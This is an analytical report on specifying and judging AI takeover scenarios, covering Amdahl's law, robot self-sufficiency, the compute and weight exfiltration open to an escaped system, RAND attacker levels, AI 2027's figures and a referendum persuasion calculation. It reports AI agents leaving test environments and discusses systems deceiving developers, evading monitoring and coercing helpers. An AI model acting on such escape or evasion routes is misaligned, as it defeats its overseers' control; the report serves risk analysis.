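Suppose a fifth of a project's work must run in real time ($f = 0.2$). A system that does everything else ten times as fast finishes the project about 3.6 times as fast. If it does everything else a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over a fifth of the original time. The overall speedup $S$ can never exceed $1/f$, so faster thinking can speed this project up at most fivefold, and a five-year plan still takes at least a year.

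The limit may be much lower for some industries. Duraisamy (2025) guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, where companies also have to build prototypes, run physical tests, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. If so, even perfect AI would make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used the same argument against the AI 2027 forecast, which assumed that progress would be 250 times faster with superintelligent AI researchers and 2,000 times faster with full superintelligence. For a 250-fold speed-up, the part of the work that AI can't accelerate must be under 0.4% of the total. The forecasters had answered that an AI can compensate for slow steps by choosing them better. For example, if experiments take half of researchers' time and AI can't run them any faster, it could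 still more than double the rate of progress by picking much more informative ones. The essay argued that AI research involves too many different activities for this to work in all of them. However, its author accepted in the comments that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding how broad the forecasters' milestones were.

Amdahl's law is correct for a fixed list of steps, but a clever system may be able to change the list. If it needs only half as many real-time tests, the fivefold limit becomes tenfold. The adviser in the boardroom can't earn a year's trust in a week, but it might persuade someone the directors have trusted for years to speak for it. That would save time but require access to one more person, so anyone writing a scenario that skips a slow step should state what the system used instead.

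### Whether AI could do without human labour

Human physical work may take AI the longest to replace. RAND's list of capabilities for an extinction scenario included the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used a similar condition as a forecasting milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Self-sufficient AI systems would have to run everything from mines and power stations to chip factories.

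Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when this might happen in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already build humanoid robots, perhaps ten thousand a year, but that these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor control software. If so, smarter AI could soon make good use of bodies that already exist. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands, because human fingers have many touch sensors and can lift a fragile object without crushing it. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* cautions that most of the impressive videos of robots folding laundry leave out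 the people standing near the machines.

Repair may matter more than dexterity. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about ten million after ten years. That might be enough to matter if the robots lasted as long as human workers do. If each robot wore out after a year, only the five million made in the last year would still be working. Lee gives the example of a robot that works for only a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down. If every robot broke down for good after a week, about 100,000 would be working at any time. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

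Lee bases much of this on products he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not widespread. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration.

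These precedents involve human engineers and products that had to make a profit. An AI that had already taken power would not need its robots to be profitable. But before then, companies will build most of the robots, and mainly the kinds that sell. Lee expects these to be specialised machines bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns. Such a factory could automate 99% of its work and still be useless to an AI that had no people to do the rest.

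Some people expect AI to shorten this stage greatly. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra expects AI to surpass top experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. It could then have people build its first robots and, within one or two years, run the whole chain without human workers. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes an even faster route, in which superintelligent systems convert car factories and create a robot economy in months. Both forecasts assume that intelligence can replace most of the trial and error that engineers have needed so far, which Lee disputes.

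Cotra and Lee disagreed for the same reason about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. An AI that has to relearn chipmaking needs time as well as intelligence, and its existing chips have to last until it succeeds.

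An AI that could not replace human physical labor might still direct it. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled work on an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more earlier than full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee expects the AI would need far more, because the jobs left to people are scattered around the world and many, such as those at a mine in Chile, need someone on site.

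Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands, a takeover would no longer need broad cooperation, and a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Scenarios in which an AI depends on humans therefore differ greatly depending on whether it needs a thousand helpers or ten million.

Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their forecast. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots and progress in general-purpose control, and would push her dates back if that progress stalled. She would also like someone to map every step of AI production and count the people each step still needs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He would accept that he was wrong if the number of cheap, reliable ones grew rapidly, even if their hands were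 clumsy, since people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work leading to small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades. Robot sales figures aren't evidence about this route, which depends most heavily on how much intelligence can achieve with few experiments.

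### What the system can reach at the start

Starting access may matter more than skill because it determines what the skill can work on. A system inside OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been running among 1.74 million H100-equivalents, enough for about ten million copies by the formula above. If a copy escaped and rented a thousand H100s, it could run only about 6,000. To close that gap through efficiency alone, it would have to cut the compute needed per copy by a factor of about 1,700. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model's work about threefold each year, and at that rate closing the gap would take nearly seven years. The escaped system might find improvements faster than people do, but it would have only 6,000 copies to look for them, while OpenAI could have millions.

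A few companies also own most of the world's AI computing power, but many other firms rent it from them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers used less than half of the total. A system that could pass as an ordinary customer might therefore obtain a lot of computing power without entering a leading laboratory, if it had money and nobody checked who was paying.

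A system also needs access to copy itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and would take about eleven hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A company that limits or monitors outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing the transfer, but a system that already has a trusted account on another company's servers may not need to send anything.

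Skill matters more when the system can use it to gain access. It might find a software flaw or persuade an employee to connect a cable, and each new machine or helper would add to its resources. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other systems in 2026. None of those agents was a superintelligence, so a scenario can't assume that a superintelligence would have only the access its developers intended to give it.

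For the server that holds only the accounts employee's chat, the specification should list every connection that physically exists, including any that are switched off. It should also state who has tried to break out of the server and what system they used, since a barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop a newer one.

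## How to build a scenario

A scenario in which one accounts employee chats with a system on an isolated server needs only a short specification. A scenario about an election or a national economy has many more parts, and writers tend to skip the ones that would get in the way of the story. A form with fixed fields helps because anyone can see which ones are blank.

### A form for the specification

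| Line | What to write |
|---|---|
| Starting date | The day the scenario begins, which also settles what tools and rival AI systems everyone else has |
| Capability | How well the system performs each kind of task it will need, against a named human group |
| Speed and copies | How many copies run at once, and how fast each one works at that number |
| Money | What the system can spend, and who could freeze it |
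| Machines | The chips, robots, laboratories and factories it controls or can rent |
| Access | The people, networks, accounts and equipment it can reach on the first day |
| Information | What it already knows about them, and what it would have to find out |
| Helpers | The people and other AI systems that will assist it, and why they would |
| Opposition | Who would resist, what they know and how quickly they can act |
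| Constraints | Steps that take a fixed time, narrow channels and physical limits |
| Goal | What the system is trying to bring about |
| Time allowed | The date by which it has to succeed |
| Success | An outcome that an outside observer could check |

The writer should also mark each entry *measured* if someone has observed it in conditions close to the scenario's, *extrapolated* if it follows from measurements by a rule the writer states, or *assumed* if the writer chose it. AI's lead over elite debaters in typed chats is measured. The ten million copies that OpenAI's chips could run are extrapolated from estimates of chip numbers and model size. The claim that nine directors will still trust their adviser after a year is assumed. A figure calculated from several entries takes the weakest mark among them, so one assumed input makes the result assumed, however exact the others are.

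Nobody can measure a superintelligence, so any scenario about one has to assume its capability. Assumed entries are therefore not a fault, and marking them lets readers see where to object. Blank lines do more harm than assumed ones. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* attaches a takeover story to a list of dangerous capabilities and says such scenarios "become possible" once AIs have them. That may be true, but a list of capabilities fills in only one of the thirteen lines.

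A writer can fill in the form by starting with a specific harm and working backwards to the minimum it requires. The methods below start from other places, and each works better for some lines of the form than for others.

### Forward narrative

A forward narrative starts from the present and works out what happens next, one period at a time. The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. The team wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. About 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than a hundred people informed the result.

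The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The story gives the amount of training for each OpenBrain model, and the number of copies and their speed for most of them. The last column of the table below shows what the team calls the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in four weeks without AI help.

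| Stage | Operations used in training | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | $4\times10^{27}$ | – | 1.5 |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | $2\times10^{28}$ | thousands | 3 |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | $10^{28}$ more | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| Agent-3, June 2027 | – | 250,000 | 10 |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | another $10^{28}$ | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 |

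The numbers come from a chain of estimates. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, one of the supplements to the scenario, set out the steps:

1. Estimate the world's AI chips. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.
2. Estimate the leading company's share, which rises to between 15 and 20%.
3. Divide that share among uses. In 2027 the company spends 6% of its computing power on running AI researchers, and by the end of the year it spends 35% on their experiments.
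4. Convert the 6% into copies and speed.

The last step shows why a form should ask for copies and speed together. Dean imagined a chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model of ten trillion parameters takes up 5 of these and other software 1.8, which leaves 11 terabytes for the running notes that each copy keeps on its task. That is enough for 440 copies. To produce one token for each of them, the chip has to read the model and all the notes, or 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy gets

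$$\frac{720}{5+11}=45\ \text{tokens a second}$$

and a thousand such chips run 440,000 copies at that speed. If the company instead spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it, the same thousand chips produce 1,350 tokens a second per copy, but for only a thousand copies. Each copy is then thirty times faster, and total output falls by a factor of about fifteen. A story that gives its AI the larger number of copies and the higher speed has used the same chips twice. Dean chose a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027.

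This method is useful because a reader can dispute a single number and see what follows. If OpenBrain devoted 3% to AI researchers instead of 6%, it would have half as many copies. The method also forces the writer to respect the constraints line. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirty times, yet progress is only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and each additional coder helps less. The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario (*About Us*).

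Dean also gave each part of the supplement a status, which is similar to marking the entries. The part on chip production is "uncertain but informed", and the part that contains the 6% is "a best guess not an informed forecast". The part on copies is also "informed", but under the weakest-mark rule it should count as assumed, because the number of copies is directly proportional to the 6%. The figures also vary between documents. Dean gives a figure of 500,000 copies for the third quarter of 2027, while the story gives 300,000 for September. Such gaps are small compared with the real uncertainty, but they are a reason not to treat the story's numbers as precise.

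Errors compound in a narrative like *AI 2027*, because each AI model helps to build the next. *AI 2027* says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. A narrative also has to choose one branch at every fork. *AI 2027* has two endings, which is better than one, but this doesn't show how likely either is.

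Vivid detail can also make a weak entry easy to miss. In the story, Chinese agents steal Agent-2, a file of about three terabytes, by taking roughly 4% of it from each of 25 servers. They keep each server below one gigabyte a second so that the traffic does not stand out, and they finish in less than two hours. This is a good example of how to specify access and constraints. But the theft works only if the thieves also have an insider with administrator's credentials and have either fooled or switched off the monitoring, and both of these conditions are assumptions.

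Readers remember the story better than the estimates. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario in a livelier style, complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had missed the supplements, which in his view turn it "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". The supplements are the part other scenario writers should copy, whatever the scenario's record as a forecast.

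### Attacker profiles

People who defend computer systems often can't predict who will attack or how, so they choose a type of attacker, describe what that attacker has to work with, and ask whether the defences would hold. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) did this for the theft of a trained AI model. It defined five levels of attacker, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied them to the theft of research ideas.

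| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Position at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3 (insider) | One employee, for example | – | Much less | Significant access to sensitive resources |
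| 4 | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, to find out what each level of attacker could do. The experts helped score each attack from 1 to 5 for each level. RAND then matched defences to the lowest level at which an attack became feasible. The main virtue of this conditional result is that a company can learn what it would need to stop a level 3 attacker without first agreeing on how likely such an attack is.

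A scenario writer can use the profiles in the same way, by picking the level closest to the AI system, looking up what such a group has managed in the past, and adjusting for the differences. The adjustment is difficult because the levels bundle together things that an AI may have in very different amounts. A system with a million copies has far more labour than a level 5 operation, but it may have no money, no legal cover and nobody who can walk into a building. An AI agent that works inside a company has an insider's access and might also have the skills of a hundred specialists. No single level describes either system. RAND acknowledged that it had simplified several factors into one scale, so it is safer to specify each factor separately than to adopt a whole level.

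RAND's scores also describe the chance that one operation succeeds. An attack with a 1% chance will succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Running copies would let a superintelligence repeat an attempt with little extra effort. The attempts would not be fully independent, though, because copies share blind spots and a clumsy failure may lead the defenders to fix the weakness the copies were trying to exploit.

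The profiles may mislead in two ways. The experts agreed much less about levels 4 and 5 than about the lower ones, so the scale is weakest at the end nearest to a superintelligence. Profiles that depend on staff and budget also go out of date. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI help almost never solved the harder hacking puzzles. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code then solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. So $1,000 buys more than it did in 2024, though this does not make a novice equal to a level 3 gang, because the puzzles have a known solution and no defender watching.

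The profiles also help with filling in the opposition line. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered several attacks feasible even at level 1, including tricking employees, using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These attacks mostly succeed because the defender has made a mistake, so a scenario in which the accounts employee's company never makes one assumes an unusually good opponent.

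### Pathway modelling

Chin's method, which covers six kinds of catastrophe, has two parts. The first sorts a risk along seven dimensions, each of which points to a type of precaution:

- Intent: whether somebody means to do harm.
- Competency: whether the harm comes from what a model can do or from its failures.
- Entity: whether people, AI systems or both bring it about.
- Polarity: whether one agent is responsible, or the harm arises from many agents interacting.
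- Linearity: whether causes follow one another in a line, or feed back on themselves.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or falls on outsiders.
- Order: whether it is a direct effect or the result of an earlier one.

A company can guard against intentional harm, for instance, by checking who its customers are, but such checks do little when harm comes from many agents interacting. In that case, somebody has to map how the agents affect one another.

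The second part traces a chain from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event that releases it and to the consequence. For gradual loss of control, Chin treats AI with general capabilities as the hazard, the displacement of human labour as the event and the loss of human autonomy as the consequence. The modeller fills in the steps between, such as people becoming unable to afford basic needs, and looks for a precaution at each one. Because most people want capable AI, Chin places the precautions for this risk mainly late in the chain, where governments can still make sure people have enough to live on.

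In the company example, the hazard might be that nine directors depend on one adviser for their information. The event is the board appointing the adviser's candidate, and the consequence is a chief executive who consults the adviser on every large decision. Writing out the steps between these shows that the adviser must at some point give different directors different reasons, and that the plan fails if the directors compare what they were told. A story could more easily leave this out.

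The method works less well when one step contains most of the difficulty. In Chin's chain for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The middle step, creating the bioweapons and drones, includes nearly everything that RAND's extinction study found hard. Chin concedes that the pathway comes from fiction and may seem unrealistic, and places most of the precautions at points before the superintelligence exists.

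The labels are also debatable. Chin classes both biological attacks and sudden loss of control as risks whose harm stays with those involved, although a pandemic or an extinction would kill billions of people who had no part in causing it. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and that each chain shows only one possible route, without probabilities. Pathway modelling is therefore good for finding missing steps and possible precautions, but the modeller still needs the form to record how much skill, time and money each step takes.

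Chin also pairs each risk with a historical event, and other scenario writers could do the same. Gradual loss of control is paired with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. The fall and recovery took less than half an hour, but the move to automated trading had taken years. A writer filling in the time line may therefore need two entries, one for how long people take to become dependent on a system and another for how quickly it can then go wrong.

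### Role-play exercises

The opposition line is the hardest to fill in alone, because one author has to decide how everyone else will react. In a role-play exercise, other people make those decisions. AI Futures Project has run this kind of exercise more than thirty times. Each session has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

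Their exercise starts in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it is the last one they consider anywhere near a robust prediction. After it, governments may consider extreme measures, and nobody can extrapolate their choices from past trends.

Every person or institution on the form's helpers and opposition lines needs a player, and so does the AI. In the company scenario, nine people could play the directors, including the sceptical finance director, and others could play the auditor and the adviser. Each director would get private messages from the adviser and a private reason to want the firm to do well. The organiser would then count how many rounds pass before two directors compare their messages, a number that a writer working alone would have made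 up. If everyone plays on one side, as the participants did in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents, the organisers learn how officials deliberate but not how a rival would exploit their delays.

Runs of the AI Futures exercise differ widely. Most end with superintelligence. In some, governments leave power to the leading company, and in others Taiwan is invaded or a world war breaks out. Whether the AI follows human intentions also varies. Cyberattacks happen in every run, which may mean that they are very likely in such a situation, or only that opening the game with a theft between rivals makes them the obvious move.

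The proportions are not probabilities, because every run has the same starting point and the players come from a fairly narrow group who know that nobody will really die. Earlier exercises also informed *AI 2027*, and the current exercise starts from it, so agreement between the exercises and the scenario is weak evidence for either.

The biggest limit of role-play is that the player representing the AI can't work out a superintelligence's best move by pretending to be one, so role-play is much better evidence about the humans in a scenario than about the AI. The player can only announce an aim, such as breaking into a bank, and the referee has to rule on whether it works. The organiser should enter that ruling on the capability line, with a mark, before the game begins.

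### A worked example: a referendum

Suppose an AI system is trying to change the expected outcome of a referendum. Ten million people will vote, and its side is behind by 52% to 48%, or 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million. If 200,000 people switch sides, the vote is tied, so the system needs 200,001 to switch to win.

| Line | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Three days before the vote, in late 2026 | Assumed |
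| Capability | 12.9 points per typed chat, against 7.3 for human persuaders | Measured |
| Speed and copies | Replies in under a second; 15,000 chats at once | Measured; assumed |
| Money and machines | Enough to rent chips for those chats | Assumed |
| Access | A chatbot that enough opposing voters will talk to | Assumed |
| Information | Which voters are on the other side | Assumed |
| Helpers | None | Assumed |
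| Opposition | None | Assumed |
| Constraints | A chat takes 14 minutes, and its effect fades | Measured |
| Goal and success | More than half of the votes cast | Assumed |
| Time allowed | Three days | Assumed |

The capability entry comes from the recontacted participants in the contest between AI and expert persuaders. To turn it into votes, treat each percentage point as 1% of the people reached. The number of conversations needed just before the vote is then

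$$\frac{200{,}000}{0.129}\approx 1.6\ \text{million}$$

At the 1.9 points that remained five to ten months later, it is

$$\frac{200{,}000}{0.019}\approx 10.5\ \text{million}$$

which is more than the whole electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3 points for the later effect, so the second figure could lie anywhere between 6 million and 50 million. On these numbers, a campaign of single conversations held the year before would very probably fail, while one held in the last few days might succeed.

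Computing power is hardly an obstacle. Holding 1.6 million conversations of 14 minutes each over three days, at eight hours a day, means running about 15,000 at once, a tiny fraction of what a large AI company could run. Superhuman skill isn't necessary either, because a large human campaign could do the same. Human persuaders with an effect of 7.3 points would need 2.7 million conversations, which 27,000 people could hold in the same three days if they never paused.

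**Reach.** Access is the demanding entry, because the system has to hold a 14-minute conversation about the referendum with nearly a third of the 5.2 million voters on the other side within three days. Suppose it runs inside a popular chatbot, two in five of those voters use the chatbot during those days, and one in ten of those users discuss the vote with it at length. That would produce 208,000 conversations and about 27,000 switched votes, which would change the result only if the sides were closer than about 50.3 to 49.7. A system twice as persuasive would still have to reach one opposing voter in seven. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They add that such long conversations are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

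Persuasion is even harder when it has to be secret. A chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks moved opinion by about one point. At that rate, a system that talked to every voter in the country would win over only 100,000 of them.

**Repetition.** If a second persuasive conversation adds as much as the first, the system could talk twice with each of 775,000 people. It would need to reach half as many people but hold the same number of conversations. If the second conversation adds half as much, the system needs about a million people and two million conversations. If the second only restores the effect that has faded, an early conversation followed by a late one is no better than the late one alone.

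**Counter-persuasion.** The form's opposition line is empty so far. If the other side's volunteers hold a million conversations with an effect of 7.3 points, they win back 73,000 votes, so the system needs 273,000 switches instead of 200,000. If the other side has an equally good AI and equal reach, the two campaigns roughly cancel out. Election officials could also publish a warning like the one that cut AI's effect by about 48% in an experiment.

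The next table shows the effects of several such changes, alone and together. The row for a month-long campaign assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments, and that it fades at a steady rate.

| Change to the scenario | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million |
| Conversations spread evenly over the last month | 2.4 million |
| The system can't tell opponents from supporters | 3.0 million |
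| Every voter has read a warning | 3.0 million |
| Volunteers win back 73,000 votes | 2.1 million |
| All four changes | 12 million |

Each change is plausible and, on its own, leaves the goal within reach on paper, but together they require more conversations than there are voters. If the margin were narrower, at 50.5 to 49.5, the system would need only 50,000 switches and about 390,000 conversations under the original entries.

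The calculation treats a point on an opinion scale as a vote, but an average shift of 12.9 points could mean that a few people reversed their views or that many moved slightly without changing sides. In the same experiments, 48% of people who began on the opposing side ended up on the AI's side. If the same share of opposing voters changed their votes after a conversation, about 420,000 conversations would be enough. But some of the participants would have switched sides without any persuasion, and crossing the middle of a scale in a paid survey is easier than changing a vote.

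The participants were also volunteers discussing policies that most of them had probably not thought about for months, whereas voters three days before a referendum have heard the main arguments many times. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The calculations also assume that everyone votes, that the polls are right and that people don't tell friends or family what they heard, although doing so could spread the effect or expose the campaign. They count only people who change sides. If the system only persuades opponents to stay at home, it has to persuade 400,000 of them, because each one closes the gap by one vote instead of two.

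## How to compare scenarios and judge their likelihood

Filling in all thirteen lines of the form makes a scenario easier to check. The main objection to such specific scenarios is that each added detail makes them less likely to come true, because it is one more thing that has to happen. Yet details often make a story more convincing.

The conjunction rule states the first half of the objection. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

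$$\Pr(A\text{ and }B)\le\Pr(A)$$

A board can't be more likely to appoint the adviser's candidate after a bad quarter than to appoint the candidate at all.

People often break this rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because each participant saw only one of the two questions. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union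 would break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and gave 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations, and gave 0.47%. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, just as a well-told account of a theft makes it easier to imagine China catching up.

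Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of respondents mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second group. When they instead asked for the number of men out of a hundred, only 25% made the mistake. A reader of scenarios can do something similar by imagining a hundred companies with the same adviser and counting those in which each event happens.

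### Many steps, many routes

Suppose a takeover story has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^6\approx 26\%$$

so a story can be probably false even though every step in it is probably true. The calculation is easy to misuse, because people tend to estimate each step as if they knew nothing about the others. A system that has already deceived its developers and copied itself to outside servers is more capable than an average guess would suggest, and it will probably find the next step easier too.

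For example, suppose there is an even chance that the system is strong, in which case each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an even chance that it is weak, in which case each succeeds 65% of the time. Each step still has an 80% chance when considered alone, but the chance of all six is now

$$\tfrac12(0.95^6)+\tfrac12(0.65^6)\approx 41\%$$

As with RAND's list of requirements, the probability of the whole story could be anywhere from zero, if some steps rule out others, to 80%, the chance of a single step, if one fact decides them all. The result also depends on how many steps the writer divides the story into. Splitting each step in two and giving each half an 80% chance lowers the result to 7%, although the story is the same.

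The usual reply to the objection is that one outcome can come about in many ways. If there are ten independent routes to a takeover and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

This explains how someone can doubt each scenario and still worry about the outcome, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing how. But the argument requires ten routes that each have a 5% chance. If each has a 0.5% chance, the total is only about 5%, and it is hard to tell 5% from 0.5% for an event that has never happened.

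Dependence between routes can have the opposite effect and lower the total probability. Suppose all ten routes require the system to hide what it is doing, there is a one in ten chance that it can, and each route then works half the time. Each route still has a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 40% for independent routes to about 10%. If instead no two routes can occur together, the total rises to 50%. A strength that helps with every step makes a scenario with many steps more likely, but when every route shares a requirement, listing more routes adds less to the total. People who expect a takeover tend to mention the first effect and sceptics the second, but both come from the same kind of dependence, and an honest estimate has to include both.

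A scenario is best read as one example of a class of scenarios. The exact theft described in *AI 2027* is very unlikely, but it is much more likely that China obtains a leading American model in some way. Writers can help by marking which details the ending depends on and which are only illustrative. The class shouldn't be too broad, though. "AI takes over somehow" covers every route, which makes it as vague as the claim that a superintelligence could take over a company.

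### Comparing scenarios by shared variables

Two stories are hard to compare if one is about a laboratory and the other about the world economy. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) describes seven well-known scenarios using the same three variables: how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and where the AI's aims go wrong. Developers may train a system towards the wrong aim, or choose a good aim but end up with a system that has learned a different one. In a companion post, Clarke and Martin added the capabilities each takeover requires, which are in the last column of the table below.

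| Scenario | Improvement | AIs that take over | What goes wrong with the aims | Ability needed to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Either | Seizing power from almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Wrong aim trained | Building and defending its own infrastructure |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Wrong aim trained | Almost none, since people hand over power |
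| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Wrong aim trained | Seizing cameras and other sensors by force, from inside the economy |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Very crude aim trained | Slightly less than in the row above |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Different aim learned | Striking during a crisis, when less ability is enough |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One | Either | Defeating other advanced AIs, with large resources |

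The table shows a trade-off between how capable the AI must be and how much a scenario assumes about society. Sudden scenarios need an extremely capable system but assume little about society, because nobody has time to respond. Gradual scenarios need much less capability, but they have to explain why people keep using AI for years despite growing warning signs. The usual explanation is that a company or country that stopped would fall behind its competitors. Finding the sudden "brain in a box" scenario far-fetched is therefore not a reason to dismiss the gradual ones. Evidence that governments respond well to accidents would count against gradual scenarios much more than sudden ones.

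Clarke and Martin also compared scenarios by how well people can fix AI misbehaviour as it appears. They argue that the danger is greatest when fixes work until the systems become very capable, because people gain confidence and hand over more control just before the fixes stop working. If fixes always work, there is no disaster, and if they never work, early accidents frighten people into slowing down.

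The table also helps people think of new scenarios. By changing its entries, Clarke and Martin devised several, including one in which a narrow AI wins because it has found a single weakness in human society. Many more are possible. In a survey they cite, AI safety and governance researchers estimated that the brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like* together covered only half of the existential catastrophes AI might cause.

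Clarke and Martin based the entries on their own readings of other people's stories, and they warn that some could be wrong. The table also has no columns for money, time or starting access, although the form shows how much these can matter.

### Changing one entry at a time

Comparing scenarios shows where they differ. To find out which difference decides the result, a writer can take one scenario, change only one entry to another plausible value and see whether the result changes. Clarke and Martin apply a version of this test to human decisions. A scenario is less plausible if it needs many people to choose badly, and more plausible if it ends the same way whatever they choose.

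AI Futures Project published a simple model in August 2026 that suits the method well. The model estimates when an AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. If AI currently speeds up coding by a factor $u$, the company reaches that point at a factor $v$, and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{v-1}{u-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave central estimates of $u=2$, $v=20$ and $d=5$. The table changes one of these at a time, using other values that the project discusses.

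| Entry changed | Months to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| The company needs a speed-up of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| The present speed-up is 4, as staff at Anthropic reported | 13 |
| The present speed-up is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 |

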